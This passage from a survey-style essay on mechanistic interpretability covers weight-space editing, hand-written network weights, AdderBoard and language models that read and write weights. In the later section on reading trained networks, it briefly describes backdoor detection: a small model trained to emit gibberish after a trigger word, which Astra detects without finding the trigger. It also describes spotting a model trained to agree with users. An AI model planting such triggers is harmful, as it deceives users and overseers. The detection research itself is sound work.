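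Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue for tying such claims to generalisation and prediction. A matching that had only memorised its training examples would then fail on new ones. However, a matching function that had itself learned to compute the depth of a bracket string would predict the results of swaps on new strings very well, even though the network contributed almost nothing. It seems safer to run the same search on a network with random weights as well. If a class of functions reaches 95% on the trained network and 90% on the random one, only the five-point difference can be evidence of what training produced.

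### The repair of a looping model

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that one language model had improved another by editing its weights. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run up to 50 batches of practice problems, but could not use gradients. It changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

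On 93% of the problems, the unedited model was still generating text when it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, usually because it was stuck in a loop. Astra traced the loops to one direction in the residual stream, written by the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. It subtracted that direction from 64 columns of each MLP's output matrix. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights in all. After the edit, 33.1% of answers reached the limit.

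Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Astra and added some of the missing controls. Every answer that the unedited model finished was correct, so its score depended almost entirely on how often it finished. Opus also raised the score, but by editing a different part of the network. It scaled down all the logits (the scores from which the model picks its next token), lowered the logit for "Wait", a word that kept restarting the reasoning, and raised the logit for the marker that ends the reasoning.

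| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | Answers reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None, as Takehi and colleagues measured it | 7.9% | 93.0% |
| Astra's edit to layers 15 and 19 | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| None, as Kundu measured it | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Opus's edit to the output scores, 50 batches | 58.1% | 32.7% |
| Only the scaling from that edit | 20.9% | 79.0% |
| No edit, sampling temperature 1.0 instead of 0.6 | 19.6% | 80.4% |

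The last two rows bear on a criticism of the original result. Temperature sets how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score divided by the temperature, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor has the same effect as raising the temperature. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeat the objection that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. Kundu's figures make that plausible, because changing the temperature alone, without looking inside the network, gained about 12 points. Temperature does not account for the whole gain, and Astra's edit, unlike Opus's, didn't alter it.

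Any repair for looping should also outperform simpler alternatives. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), which studies loops in a different model, uses retrying a looping answer as the baseline for any method that changes weights. Sampling is random, so a model that loops on one attempt at a problem may not loop on the next.

To make the repair, Astra had to diagnose the fault correctly. The model could often solve the problems but failed to stop. If that diagnosis is right and the edit only removes loops, a similar edit should not help a model that rarely loops. Takehi and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 270M, and its score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Kundu found no gain on Gemma either. Both results fit the diagnosis, though the comparison isn't perfect because Gemma is a weaker model that may be hard to improve by any small edit.

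But the diagnosis doesn't require looking at the weights. In Kundu's runs, Opus found the looping just by reading its first batch of practice answers.

The claim about layers 15 and 19 goes further, and the edit's success is poor evidence for it, for the reason Hase and colleagues found with facts. Opus fixed the same fault at the output, using directions almost at right angles to the difference between looping and normal activations. It had decided against removing that difference because the difference also reflected ordinary reasoning and the difficulty of the problem. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that gradient descent, which doesn't use any explanation of why the model loops, also finds tiny edits that stop the loops, and that the core of one such edit amounts to adding a constant vector to the activations.

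Astra's own record also looks partly like trial and error. Its edits reached only 12.3% with 10 batches of practice problems and 14.1% with 25, and the successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Takehi and colleagues tried each number of batches only once, so nobody knows how often 50 would be enough. *Tree-Ising* (2026) divides the work into choosing the layers, setting an objective and searching for the exact changes, and replaces the search with an explicit optimisation.

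The side effects were mostly good. In Astra's case, scores on a test of following instructions rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Kundu found that the model sometimes failed to finish even when it stopped looping, contrary to the prediction that "it will stop looping and finish". After Opus's edits, between 1.4% and 7.1% of answers still looped, but 29% to 39% still reached the limit because the model rambled on without repeating itself.

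Researchers could test the claim about the direction itself by adding that direction to the activations of a run that would normally finish and seeing whether the model starts to loop. They could also subtract a random direction of the same length from the same 128 columns. If the random direction worked about as well, the repair would still be useful, but Astra's explanation of it would lose most of its support. *A Bias in Disguise* notes that earlier work on these repairs had no such control for where the edit was made.

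## Writing equivalent weights by hand

When Richard Feynman died in 1988, his blackboard at Caltech still read "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Creating a neural network is a demanding test of understanding only if the creator has to do it without training the network, because anyone who can run a training algorithm can create one.

Researchers work out an algorithm from a trained network's weights and activations and write it down. They then take a network whose weights are all zero and set the weights to follow the written algorithm, without using gradient descent. Finally, they check whether corresponding units in the two networks respond alike to the same inputs, whether the outputs agree, and how well the original works when the hand-made part replaces its own.

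Someone who copied the original weights would pass all these comparisons without understanding anything. One safeguard is to write the new weights without looking at the old ones, which software engineers call a clean-room reimplementation. Another is to generate the weights with a program much shorter than the list of weights. An author who keeps adjusting constants until the responses match is doing a slow version of training, so we also need to know how many constants they adjusted and which inputs they used.

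Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because being unable to write something is different from being unable to understand it. Astronomers, for example, understand a good deal about stars but can't make one. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on whether anyone can read meaning in a network's numbers, makes the same distinction. It also claims that nobody can write weights by hand and that nothing suggests anyone ever will, which is false for small networks, as the examples below show.

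### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The best-known attempt concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of ten neurons in one of the network's early layers that fire on curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation.

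In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds its ten curve neurons. The earliest neurons respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. The next layers combine these into rough lines, then into cleaner lines and early curve detectors, which feed the curve neurons.

In the last of these steps, a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. When the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the grid has positive weights in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. A neuron that detects an arch therefore adds up the evidence from each point along the arch that a piece of curve runs in the right direction. When the two prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. This probably explains why the ten final neurons don't fire on upside-down versions of their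 preferred curve, although the early detectors fire weakly on them.

The ten neurons are nearly rotated copies of one another, and so are many of the neurons that feed them, so a person can write one template and rotate it. The whole circuit has about 50,000 weights, but because of this repetition a person has to understand only about 1,000 numbers. In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. He set the values without consulting the original weights.

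Cammarata and colleagues compared the two versions by drawing artificial curves of known radius and orientation and recording how strongly each neuron responded. They report that the hand-made neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

This is good evidence that the written algorithm detects curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 detects them in the same way, because any competent curve detector would respond most at its preferred orientation. The original neurons also have properties that an engineer would be unlikely to add. They fire slightly more if short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, and some barely visible changes to a drawn curve shift their activation by several standard deviations. A handwritten version would be much more convincing evidence if it reproduced these quirks without its author planning them.

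The one clear mismatch was that the natural neurons respond to curves in almost any colour or texture, whereas the hand-made ones were not robust to such changes. This mismatch is useful because it suggests that the explanation left out whatever parts of the circuit deal with colour and texture.

In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that researchers can also splice hand-written weights into the original network to replace the part they have understood, and called this "a very high standard for understanding systems". He gave no figure for how accurately the network then classified images.

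It would be better to score the hand-made curve neurons on images for which removing the natural ones changes the network's answer than to measure loss recovered on ordinary photographs. Loss recovered would use the network without its curve neurons as the baseline. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, so removing ten of them may barely affect its loss on ordinary photographs, leaving hardly any loss to recover.

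Matching the ten neurons would not account for all of the network's curve detection. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found more curve detectors, which researchers had missed when looking at single neurons and which fill gaps in the range of orientations the known neurons cover. A comparison of units can't reveal such omissions, because it only includes the units that somebody thought to rebuild.

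### Three grades of equivalence

A hand-made network may match a trained one only in its outputs, or also in the quantities it computes along the way, or in the weights themselves. The small networks below show how two networks can match in one of these ways but not another. Each takes a number *x* and has two hidden units that use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

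| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, *h*₁ | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(−2*x*) | ReLU(*x*) |
| Second unit, *h*₂ | ReLU(−*x*) | ReLU(3*x*) | ReLU(*x* + 10) |
| Output | *h*₁ + *h*₂ | *h*₁/2 + *h*₂/3 | 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ + 10 |
| Units and output at *x* = 3 | 3, 0 → 3 | 0, 9 → 3 | 3, 13 → 3 |
| Units and output at *x* = −4 | 0, 4 → 4 | 8, 0 → 4 | 0, 6 → 4 |
| Units and output at *x* = −12 | 0, 12 → 12 | 24, 0 → 12 | 0, 0 → 10 |

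Networks A and B both compute the absolute value of *x*, and they are really the same network. B has A's two units in the opposite order, with the weights into each unit multiplied by a positive number and the weight out of that unit divided by the same number. Neither change affects the output of a ReLU network. Researchers call such changes symmetries and have to undo them before comparing weights. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, so comparing weights number by number would almost always fail, even for networks that differ only in the order of their units.

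Network C gives the same outputs as A and B for every *x* of −10 or more, but computes them differently. In A and B, one unit handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones, but this explanation is wrong for C. Comparing outputs on inputs between −10 and 10 could not reveal the mistake, though looking at C's second unit would reveal it immediately.

Two networks can also compute the same quantities even when no reordering or rescaling makes their weights match. For example, if two earlier units always have the same value, a later unit can take all of it from one of them or half from each. A test that required identical weights would then reject a correct account of the algorithm. For most purposes the middle grade is the right target, and it corresponds to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. The curve reconstruction was meant to be approximately equivalent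 at this level.

### Compiling a program into weights

Setting weights one at a time is slow and error-prone. In 2021 Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. A RASP program works on the whole input sequence at once. It can apply a function to the value at each position, which an MLP can do, or select certain positions and average their values, which an attention head can do.

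A program of this kind for the bracket task could work as follows:

1. Turn each opening bracket into 1 and each closing bracket into −1.
2. At each position, average these values over that position and all earlier ones.
3. Mark every position where the average is negative.
4. Average the marks over the whole string. Answer "balanced" if there are no marks and the average from step 2 is zero at the last position.

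For "())(" the averages in step 2 are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The third is negative, so the answer is "unbalanced", even though the string has two brackets of each kind. The program uses a running average instead of the running depth from earlier sections because attention takes averages rather than sums. This doesn't change the answer, which depends only on the signs of these values, because the average and the depth always have the same sign.

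*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that the compiler writes each rule for selecting positions into an attention matrix. It turns functions with finitely many possible inputs into lookup tables and approximates continuous functions to whatever accuracy the user needs.

Because the compiled network implements a known program, researchers can use it to test an interpretability method by checking whether the method recovers that program.

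Success on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, unlike trained networks, Tracr's transformers use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the selected positions. They also often have more layers than they need and far wider activations than a trained network would. One benchmark tries to narrow the gap for 86 programs by training a more ordinary-looking network for each until interventions on it have the same effects as on the compiled version.

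Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction, from network to program. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how Friedman and colleagues trained transformers under constraints that let them convert the trained network into a readable program. The program matches the constrained network exactly, but an ordinary transformer trained on the same task may work differently.

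Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns that their programs specify with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied, and the patterns for reversing a string matched only partly.

### The smallest network that can add

In AdderBoard, a 2026 contest that Papailiopoulos maintains, contestants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two numbers of up to ten digits with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random sums. They have submitted many solutions, some written by hand and others trained. The contest began when Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding assistants to train such a network, and contestants have since built much smaller ones.

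| Entry | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest with hand-written weights | 10 | 100% |
| Smallest with trained weights | 62 | 100% |
| A slightly larger trained entry | 95 | 99.03% |
| Codex's original trained network | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Claude Code's original trained network | 6,080 | 100% |

These counts depend heavily on the rules. A value that the network uses in several places counts once, and a fixed scheme for encoding positions counts as nothing, so an author can put part of the solution into the architecture for free. The author of *TinyAdder*, a hand-written network with nine parameters, admits that it pushes the rules. (Seven of the 21 hand-written entries on the board list an AI coding assistant among the tools that built them.)

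The gap between 10 and 62 parameters exists partly because gradient descent has to find the trained solution, whereas a person writing a network by hand can set each weight directly. The result of training also depends on the examples used. One contestant, who reports a trained network with only 57 parameters, says that including more sums with carries raised the share of successful training runs from about 10% to 100%. The smallest network that someone can write by hand may therefore be very different from the one that training produces.

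The hand-written entries also differ from one another. Several add perfectly by arranging attention so that each output digit draws on the matching pair of input digits. The entry with 36 parameters also adds perfectly, but its attention falls by a factor of ten with each step back through the text, which makes a weighted sum of the digits proportional to the number.

### From a solution to a reconstruction

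Papailiopoulos describes a hand-written entry as a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find that solution. Such an entry is not evidence of how any trained network adds, because different methods of addition give the same sums, just as the two bracket algorithms give the same labels.

To get such evidence, researchers need a comparison that would come out differently for different algorithms. For adders, they could compare 14 + 23 and 12 + 23 at the point where the network produces the tens digit. A network that works column by column needs only 1 + 2 and the fact that there is no carry, so it should rely on the same quantities for both sums. A network that adds the whole numbers should hold something like 37 for the first sum and 35 for the second. If the trained network matches the hand-written one on this comparison, and swapping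 the relevant activation changes its answer as it would in the hand-written network, the match is some evidence of how the trained network adds.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* analyses a trained one-layer transformer and finds that it processes the digits in parallel streams. An accurate reconstruction would have to do the same. It would also have to make the same errors, which occur mostly on rare sums where a carry passes through several columns whose digits add up to 9.

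As with Mehta and colleagues' language tasks, the network's errors are a better test of a reconstruction than its right answers. The trained AdderBoard entry with 95 parameters got 97 of the 10,000 sums wrong. A perfect hand-written adder would agree with it 99.03% of the time and predict none of its errors. A faithful reconstruction should get the same 97 sums wrong, preferably with the same wrong digits.

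A network can also score high accuracy with an algorithm that is wrong in general. Suppose a network looks back at most three columns to decide whether a carry arrives. It would get 1 instead of 10,001 for 1236 + 8765, because the only column that starts a carry is four places back from the leading digit. But only about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums contain three columns in a row that each add up to 9, with a carry coming in from the right, so the network would score about 99.7%. The contest's checking script would expose the error because it includes ten edge cases with the longest carry chains. An author who wrote a correct adder and compared it with this network on random sums would probably dismiss the rare disagreements as noise.

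Another control would help with the splicing test. Someone who has never studied InceptionV1 could write a curve detector from general knowledge of geometry, with the same freedom to adjust its scale, and splice it into the network. If it worked as well as the version based on the network's weights, success on the test would show that the later layers need some kind of curve detector there, but would not support any particular account of how the original works.

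### Noise, redundancy and memorised facts

Olah and colleagues say that the curve neurons have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. A hand-made version normally sets these weights to zero. This is harmless if they are noise left over from training, but small weights can add up. If 10,000 of them each contribute 0.001, the total is typically about 0.1 when their signs are random, and 10 when they all have the same sign. Researchers can check whether the small weights matter by zeroing them in the original network. If its behaviour changes, the hand-made version is missing something, even if it matched the original on the inputs they tried.

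Someone writing weights by hand can easily leave out redundancy because they have no reason to write the same mechanism twice. A hand-written version of GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit could omit the backup heads and still give the same answers on every sentence as long as both networks were intact. To see the difference, researchers would have to damage corresponding parts of both networks and compare the results.

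A hand-written network may also be tidier than the original. In the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described superposition as the central obstacle to this kind of work. *Zoom In* gives an example from InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Someone writing the weights by hand would probably give cars and dogs separate neurons. The new network might then handle a photograph of a dog in a car better than the original does, which would be an error in the reconstruction.

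Size is a more basic limit. Writing 100 billion weights at one per second would take over 3,000 years, and the largest language models already had more weights than that when Olah gave his interview. For a network that large, a person has to write a program that generates the weights, which only saves work where the network has regularities like the rotated copies in the curve circuit.

Memorised facts have few such regularities. No rule yields the capital of every country, so an author has to list them. If the list came from an encyclopedia, the new network would answer well but wouldn't share the original's mistakes and gaps. To reproduce those, the author would have to copy the entries from the original network. They could still write the lookup mechanism by hand and fill it with the copied entries. This would test whether they understood how the network stores and retrieves a fact, but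 it wouldn't explain why the network stores those particular facts.

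## Language models that write and read weights

On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term *weight-space programming*. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines it as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, guided by a plain-language description instead of gradient descent. The MIT team reported the repair of the looping Qwen model, and also that GPT-6 Astra had written a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra produced the network in a single reply, without running any code.

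Having a language model write the weights of a small network removes much of the labour that made hand-writing a slow test of understanding. It also makes success harder to interpret. A person who writes working weights presumably knows what they do, but someone who asks a model for them may know nothing about the result, and the model may be reproducing a network from its training data. Most of these experiments also test whether the model can write a network that does a task well, not whether it can write one that works like a particular trained network.

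### Breakout in one reply

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days checking the MIT results. Their networks play a miniature Breakout on a 10 × 10 grid. Six channels mark where each kind of object is, which gives 600 inputs. These feed two layers of 32 units and then six outputs, one for each action, with 20,486 weights in total. Astra received the game's rules and source code and wrote three networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 for the MIT network.

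To check whether Astra was recalling an existing network, the researchers invented a mirrored version of Breakout and an upside-down one. The network for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these, but the networks Astra wrote for them averaged 515 on both, so it is very unlikely that Astra copied finished weights. It may still have known the strategy of moving the paddle to where the ball will land, since many people could describe it.

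The MIT team compared its written network with one of the same shape trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. After 500 million steps, the trained network scored only 25. Goworek and colleagues think this baseline is probably weak, though they did not retrain it. They cite a 2024 result of about 679 for a well-tuned PPO on the same game, though the setup and scoring may differ. Even if the comparison were fair, the written network's higher score would not make it a reconstruction of the trained one, because a faithful reconstruction should also score about 25.

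The network in the MIT post has only 815 non-zero weights and uses only 6 of its 32 first-layer units. A simplified example shows how someone can choose such weights without training. Suppose the columns of the grid are numbered, and a unit has a weight of *c* from each ball cell in column *c* and −*c* from each paddle cell in column *c*. If the ball is in column 7 and the paddle is in column 4, the unit receives 7 − 4 = 3. A large weight from this unit to "move right" then makes the network choose that action. If the ball is further left than the paddle, the sum is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, and a second unit with the opposite signs can trigger "move left". Astra's network also calculates how the ball will bounce off the walls.

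Goworek and colleagues compared the weights of two written Breakout networks with those of a trained one:

| | Written by Astra | Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights set | 4% | 6% | Nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | 108 | Below 9 |

Slightly older models could already write the strategy as a program. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 on Breakout, but the network it wrote scored only 31. Astra's program scored 696 and its networks averaged 457. The new skill seems to be translating a program into weights.

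Recognising handwritten digits is a harder test of that skill, because nobody has a short program for it. Astra wrote networks without access to any images, and they averaged 50% accuracy. The networks look for strokes, loops and ink in certain regions, then compare the pattern with several imagined versions of each digit. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82%, and a trained network of the same shape scored 97%. Both methods had 60,000 images to learn from, so some of Astra's shortfall reflects a lack of data rather than a lack of knowledge about networks. Giving Astra the trained network's weights would show how much of the gap it could close.

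### Turning the network back into Python

If a written network is a translated program, it should be possible to translate it back. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, along with the game's rules and source code. The models could analyse the weights in Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Nothing enforced these instructions, though another agent later found no breaches. Each model wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

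Perfect agreement alone is weak evidence, since a bare trace of the network's arithmetic would also agree in every case. Both models also explained the units in the same way, and their explanation matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the network, which is stronger evidence. In the first layer, two units encode the ball's direction and four compute its landing column. The second layer moves the paddle to that column. Both models also pointed out that the network ignores the bricks, which someone reasoning only from the rules of Breakout might not have guessed.

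The same two models also decompiled weaker networks, including one that scored 14 and one that scored 1, and their programs again matched every move tested. I put more weight on this than on the result for the good network. If a model had ignored the weights and written a sensible Breakout player, that player would often have moved differently from a network that plays terribly, so these programs must have captured the networks' mistakes.

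GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, decompiled Astra's network too, although it couldn't write a strong one itself. Reading a network of this kind may therefore be easier than writing one.

### Reading trained networks

Astra and Opus 5.5 each looked at the weights of four trained game-playing networks three times and named the right game all 12 times. When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so they had been using information in the weights.

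Most of that information is in the first layer. If no object of a given kind ever appears in a cell during training, the weights from that input keep their small starting values. Large weights therefore mark the cells where objects appeared. With a simple heatmap of these weights, a person can see the row along which Breakout's paddle moves without knowing anything about the rest of the network.

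To find out whether Astra read any further, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games. In their Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to one of nine holes and hits the mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and interpreted "do nothing" as an action the player avoids. In another game, the player can't leave the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one run out of three, Astra inferred this from the weights, reasoning that two strongly weighted actions that don't move the player must do something else. In the other two runs, it described the player as catching things.

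In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found a similar pattern with image classifiers. Opus 5.5 received every weight as text and had no tools. It noticed that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, treated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 differently from the other six. Those four are the vehicles in the dataset's usual order, and the rest are animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus still found the new grouping, but it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted, because it kept assigning names in the usual order.

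It also described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. Its local arithmetic was sometimes very good, though. From the statistics stored in one network, it correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three updates. Most of these results come from single runs, so the errors show what can go wrong but are weaker evidence of how often.

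Kundu gave Opus 5.5 more to work with. It had the middle layers of three small language models, and could use Python to analyse the weights but not to run the models. Its task was to find the induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. In all 15 runs, Opus's answer included the head that Kundu had identified by running the full model. Opus multiplied the heads' weight matrices together to work out what each head attends to and passes on, a published method that the prompt did not mention.

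Opus did much worse at identifying the models' training text. It answered "English" all 15 times, although two of the three models had been trained on Python code and romanised Japanese.

Kundu also made three pairs of language models, with one model in each pair trained to agree with whatever the user suggested. Opus picked the agreeable model from weights alone in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed all four attempts in the MIT study. But Kundu tried each pair only twice, and the two attempts usually relied on the same evidence. Random guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight, so this isn't very strong evidence.

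Kundu's check measured how much a head attends to the user's suggestion, and none of the places where Opus located the difference passed it. The check doesn't refute Opus's claims, however, because they were about what the heads copy. When Opus could also look at attention patterns, all six of its attempts named heads that passed.

Recognising that something is wrong with a network can also require little knowledge of what it does. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra distinguished it from a clean model in all 10 runs, but never found the trigger or described the behaviour. It had detected that some rare tokens had trained weights in one model and apparently untrained weights in the other, probably because those tokens appeared in the gibberish.

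### One training update

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested how well language models could write network weights for 20 unpublished games. The models wrote weights for a fixed architecture with 57,289 parameters and could revise them after seeing failures. On unseen levels, the networks written by Astra, one of the models, succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 100% for its Python programs.

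When models could also design the network, the four strongest improved to between 68% and 90%. But 93% of the parameters in these networks were exactly zero, and 90% of the others were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls the networks programs in network form. Ordinary numerical programs with similar limits on computation averaged 91%, compared with 79% for the networks.

Lehmann then trained some of the fixed-design networks further with PPO to try to improve them. The first update cut their success rate from 51% to 4%. A random change of the same size cut it to 6%, so the drop was mostly due to the networks' sensitivity to almost any change, rather than the direction of PPO's update. Even noise one ten-millionth the typical size of the weights reduced success to 31%. Much of that damage came from changing weights that should have been exactly zero. When noise was added only to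 the non-zero weights, success fell less, to 45%.

The models may still have understood what they had written. A program can also stop working if someone changes one character, even when its author understands it. Lehmann tested the explanations more directly by removing components of five strong networks after writing down what should happen. Fourteen of the 17 predictions were right. For example, one model had described part of a network as a flood fill, which spreads a mark across connected cells, and removing that part reduced success from 97% to zero.

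This fragility shows that these networks are poor substitutes for trained ones. They could still provide more varied test cases than Tracr's compiled networks, but, as with Tracr's, an interpretability method might succeed on them only because of their exact zeros and on/off switches.

### Compiling programs or understanding networks

The results on writing look mostly like skill at compiling programs. In Lehmann's fixed design, in all 19 cases where a model's first network solved at least half of the attempts on a game, its first Python program did too. This doesn't prove that the model wrote a program first, since any format harder than Python could produce the same pattern. But Kundu's experiments point the same way, because every network that Opus wrote without feedback implemented a known type of controller. One balanced a pole on a cart using six non-zero numbers out of 4,610.

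Language models that can choose what kind of network to write avoid the structures that training favours. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three models to build networks that answer school science questions. All three wrote tables of facts with a fixed procedure for looking them up. Opus's first table answered 50.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.1% when Opus had to write a small transformer. Deleting one written line changed about one answer out of 3,530, which makes the table easy to inspect and correct. A pretrained language model with 752 million parameters scored 82.1% after fine-tuning, but nobody can trace its answers to single lines.

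On the other hand, compiling a strategy into weights without testing them requires accurate knowledge of what units and layers compute. Someone could know how to play Breakout, and how to program it, without being able to do this. Finding induction heads by multiplying weight matrices goes further, because it is real interpretability work on trained networks. Neel Nanda takes roughly this view in a post that Goworek and colleagues cite. He describes Astra as "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research" and doesn't find this spooky.

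Language models' ability to write and read weights still seems uneven. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) scored models from 0 to 1 on 42 tasks. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83 for writing networks and 0.74 for reading them, but 0.40 for repairing them. These are lower bounds, because runs that the automatic audit flagged count as zero until someone reviews them. On tasks that required telling an impossible edit from a difficult one, it scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. To do well on these, a model has to judge whether a network lacks an ability or has it but fails to use it, which someone who understood the network would have a good chance of getting right.

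Knowing how to build networks and knowing how a particular trained network works are partly separate skills, and most of the impressive results concern building. The 200-word rebuild test could measure understanding of a trained network if researchers applied it to one. The PPO network that scored 25 on Breakout would be a good subject, because a model that ignored the description and wrote a competent player would produce one that scores hundreds of points more than the original and hits balls that the original misses.

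## Description length as a measure of explanation

Mehta and colleagues limited their descriptions to 200 words, but a word limit doesn't help anyone choose between a 50-word description that gets some inputs wrong and a 200-word one that gets them all right. Description length is a way to compare the two by the number of bits one person would have to send for another to reproduce the behaviour exactly.

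The sender transmits the explanation, followed by corrections for whatever it gets wrong. Information theorists call this a *two-part code*:

description length = bits for the explanation + bits for the corrections

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, describe it with two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the inputs. Alice wants to send Bob the correct outputs in as few bits as possible. If her explanation gives the correct output a probability of *p*, that output costs −log₂ *p* bits. An output with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one that the explanation gets right with certainty costs nothing. (The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, adds up similar quantities under the name surprise accounting.)

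Suppose Alice has to send the bracket network's labels for every string of a given length:

| Explanation | Agreement, ten brackets | Corrections, ten brackets | Corrections, twenty brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,024 bits | 1,048,576 bits |
| Always "unbalanced" | 95.9% | 249 bits | 124,200 bits |
| Equal numbers of each bracket | 79.5% | 160 bits | 81,200 bits |
| Running depth | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

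The counting rule agrees with the network less often than the constant answer does, but its errors take fewer bits to correct. Every string it calls unbalanced is unbalanced, so Alice only has to pick out the 42 balanced strings from 252 candidates instead of all 1,024. The rule therefore contains information about the network that the agreement rate does not reflect.

The explanation also takes bits. At 8 bits per character, "balanced if depth never goes below 0 and ends at 0" takes 400 bits, and "balanced if counts match" takes 192. For strings of ten brackets, corrections bring the total for the second rule, which is false, to 352 bits, so it gives the shorter code. For strings of twenty, its code is about 81,000 bits longer than the true rule's.

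The verdict also depends on the code. A code that used the predictability of English to need only 2 bits per character would shorten the true rule to 100 bits and the false one to 208, corrections included. Mathematicians try to avoid such arbitrariness with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the program produces. Shaw and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to codes for transformers, but note that the fixed number becomes negligible only for large datasets. In the ten-bracket case, 50 bits were enough to decide between a true explanation and a false one.

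### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argued in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) that understanding something means holding a compact representation of it from which one can generate the information one needs. On his account, one person understands a thing better than another if they can get more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. For example, someone who knows the depth rule understands the bracket network better than someone who has memorised its 1,024 labels.

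Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Wilkenfeld when they say that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. Wilkenfeld's account covers both how compact a representation is and the ability to use it, but a two-part code measures only compactness. A compressed computer file, for example, is compact, but nobody can answer questions from it without decompressing it first.

### Charging for an autoencoder's dictionary

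A sparse autoencoder fits this framework well because its output is already a kind of code. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 dictionary entries and describes each activation, a list of 768 numbers, with 32 active entries. Sending the 768 numbers directly at 8 bits each would take 6,144 bits. With the dictionary, it takes log₂ C(16384, 32), or about 330 bits, to specify which 32 entries are active, and another 256 bits to send their strengths at 8 bits each. The total is about 586 bits, less than a tenth of what sending the numbers directly would take.

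Bob also needs the dictionary, which has 16,384 entries of 768 numbers each, or about 100 million bits. Using the dictionary saves 5,558 bits per activation, so the total saving exceeds the size of the dictionary after about 18,000 activations.

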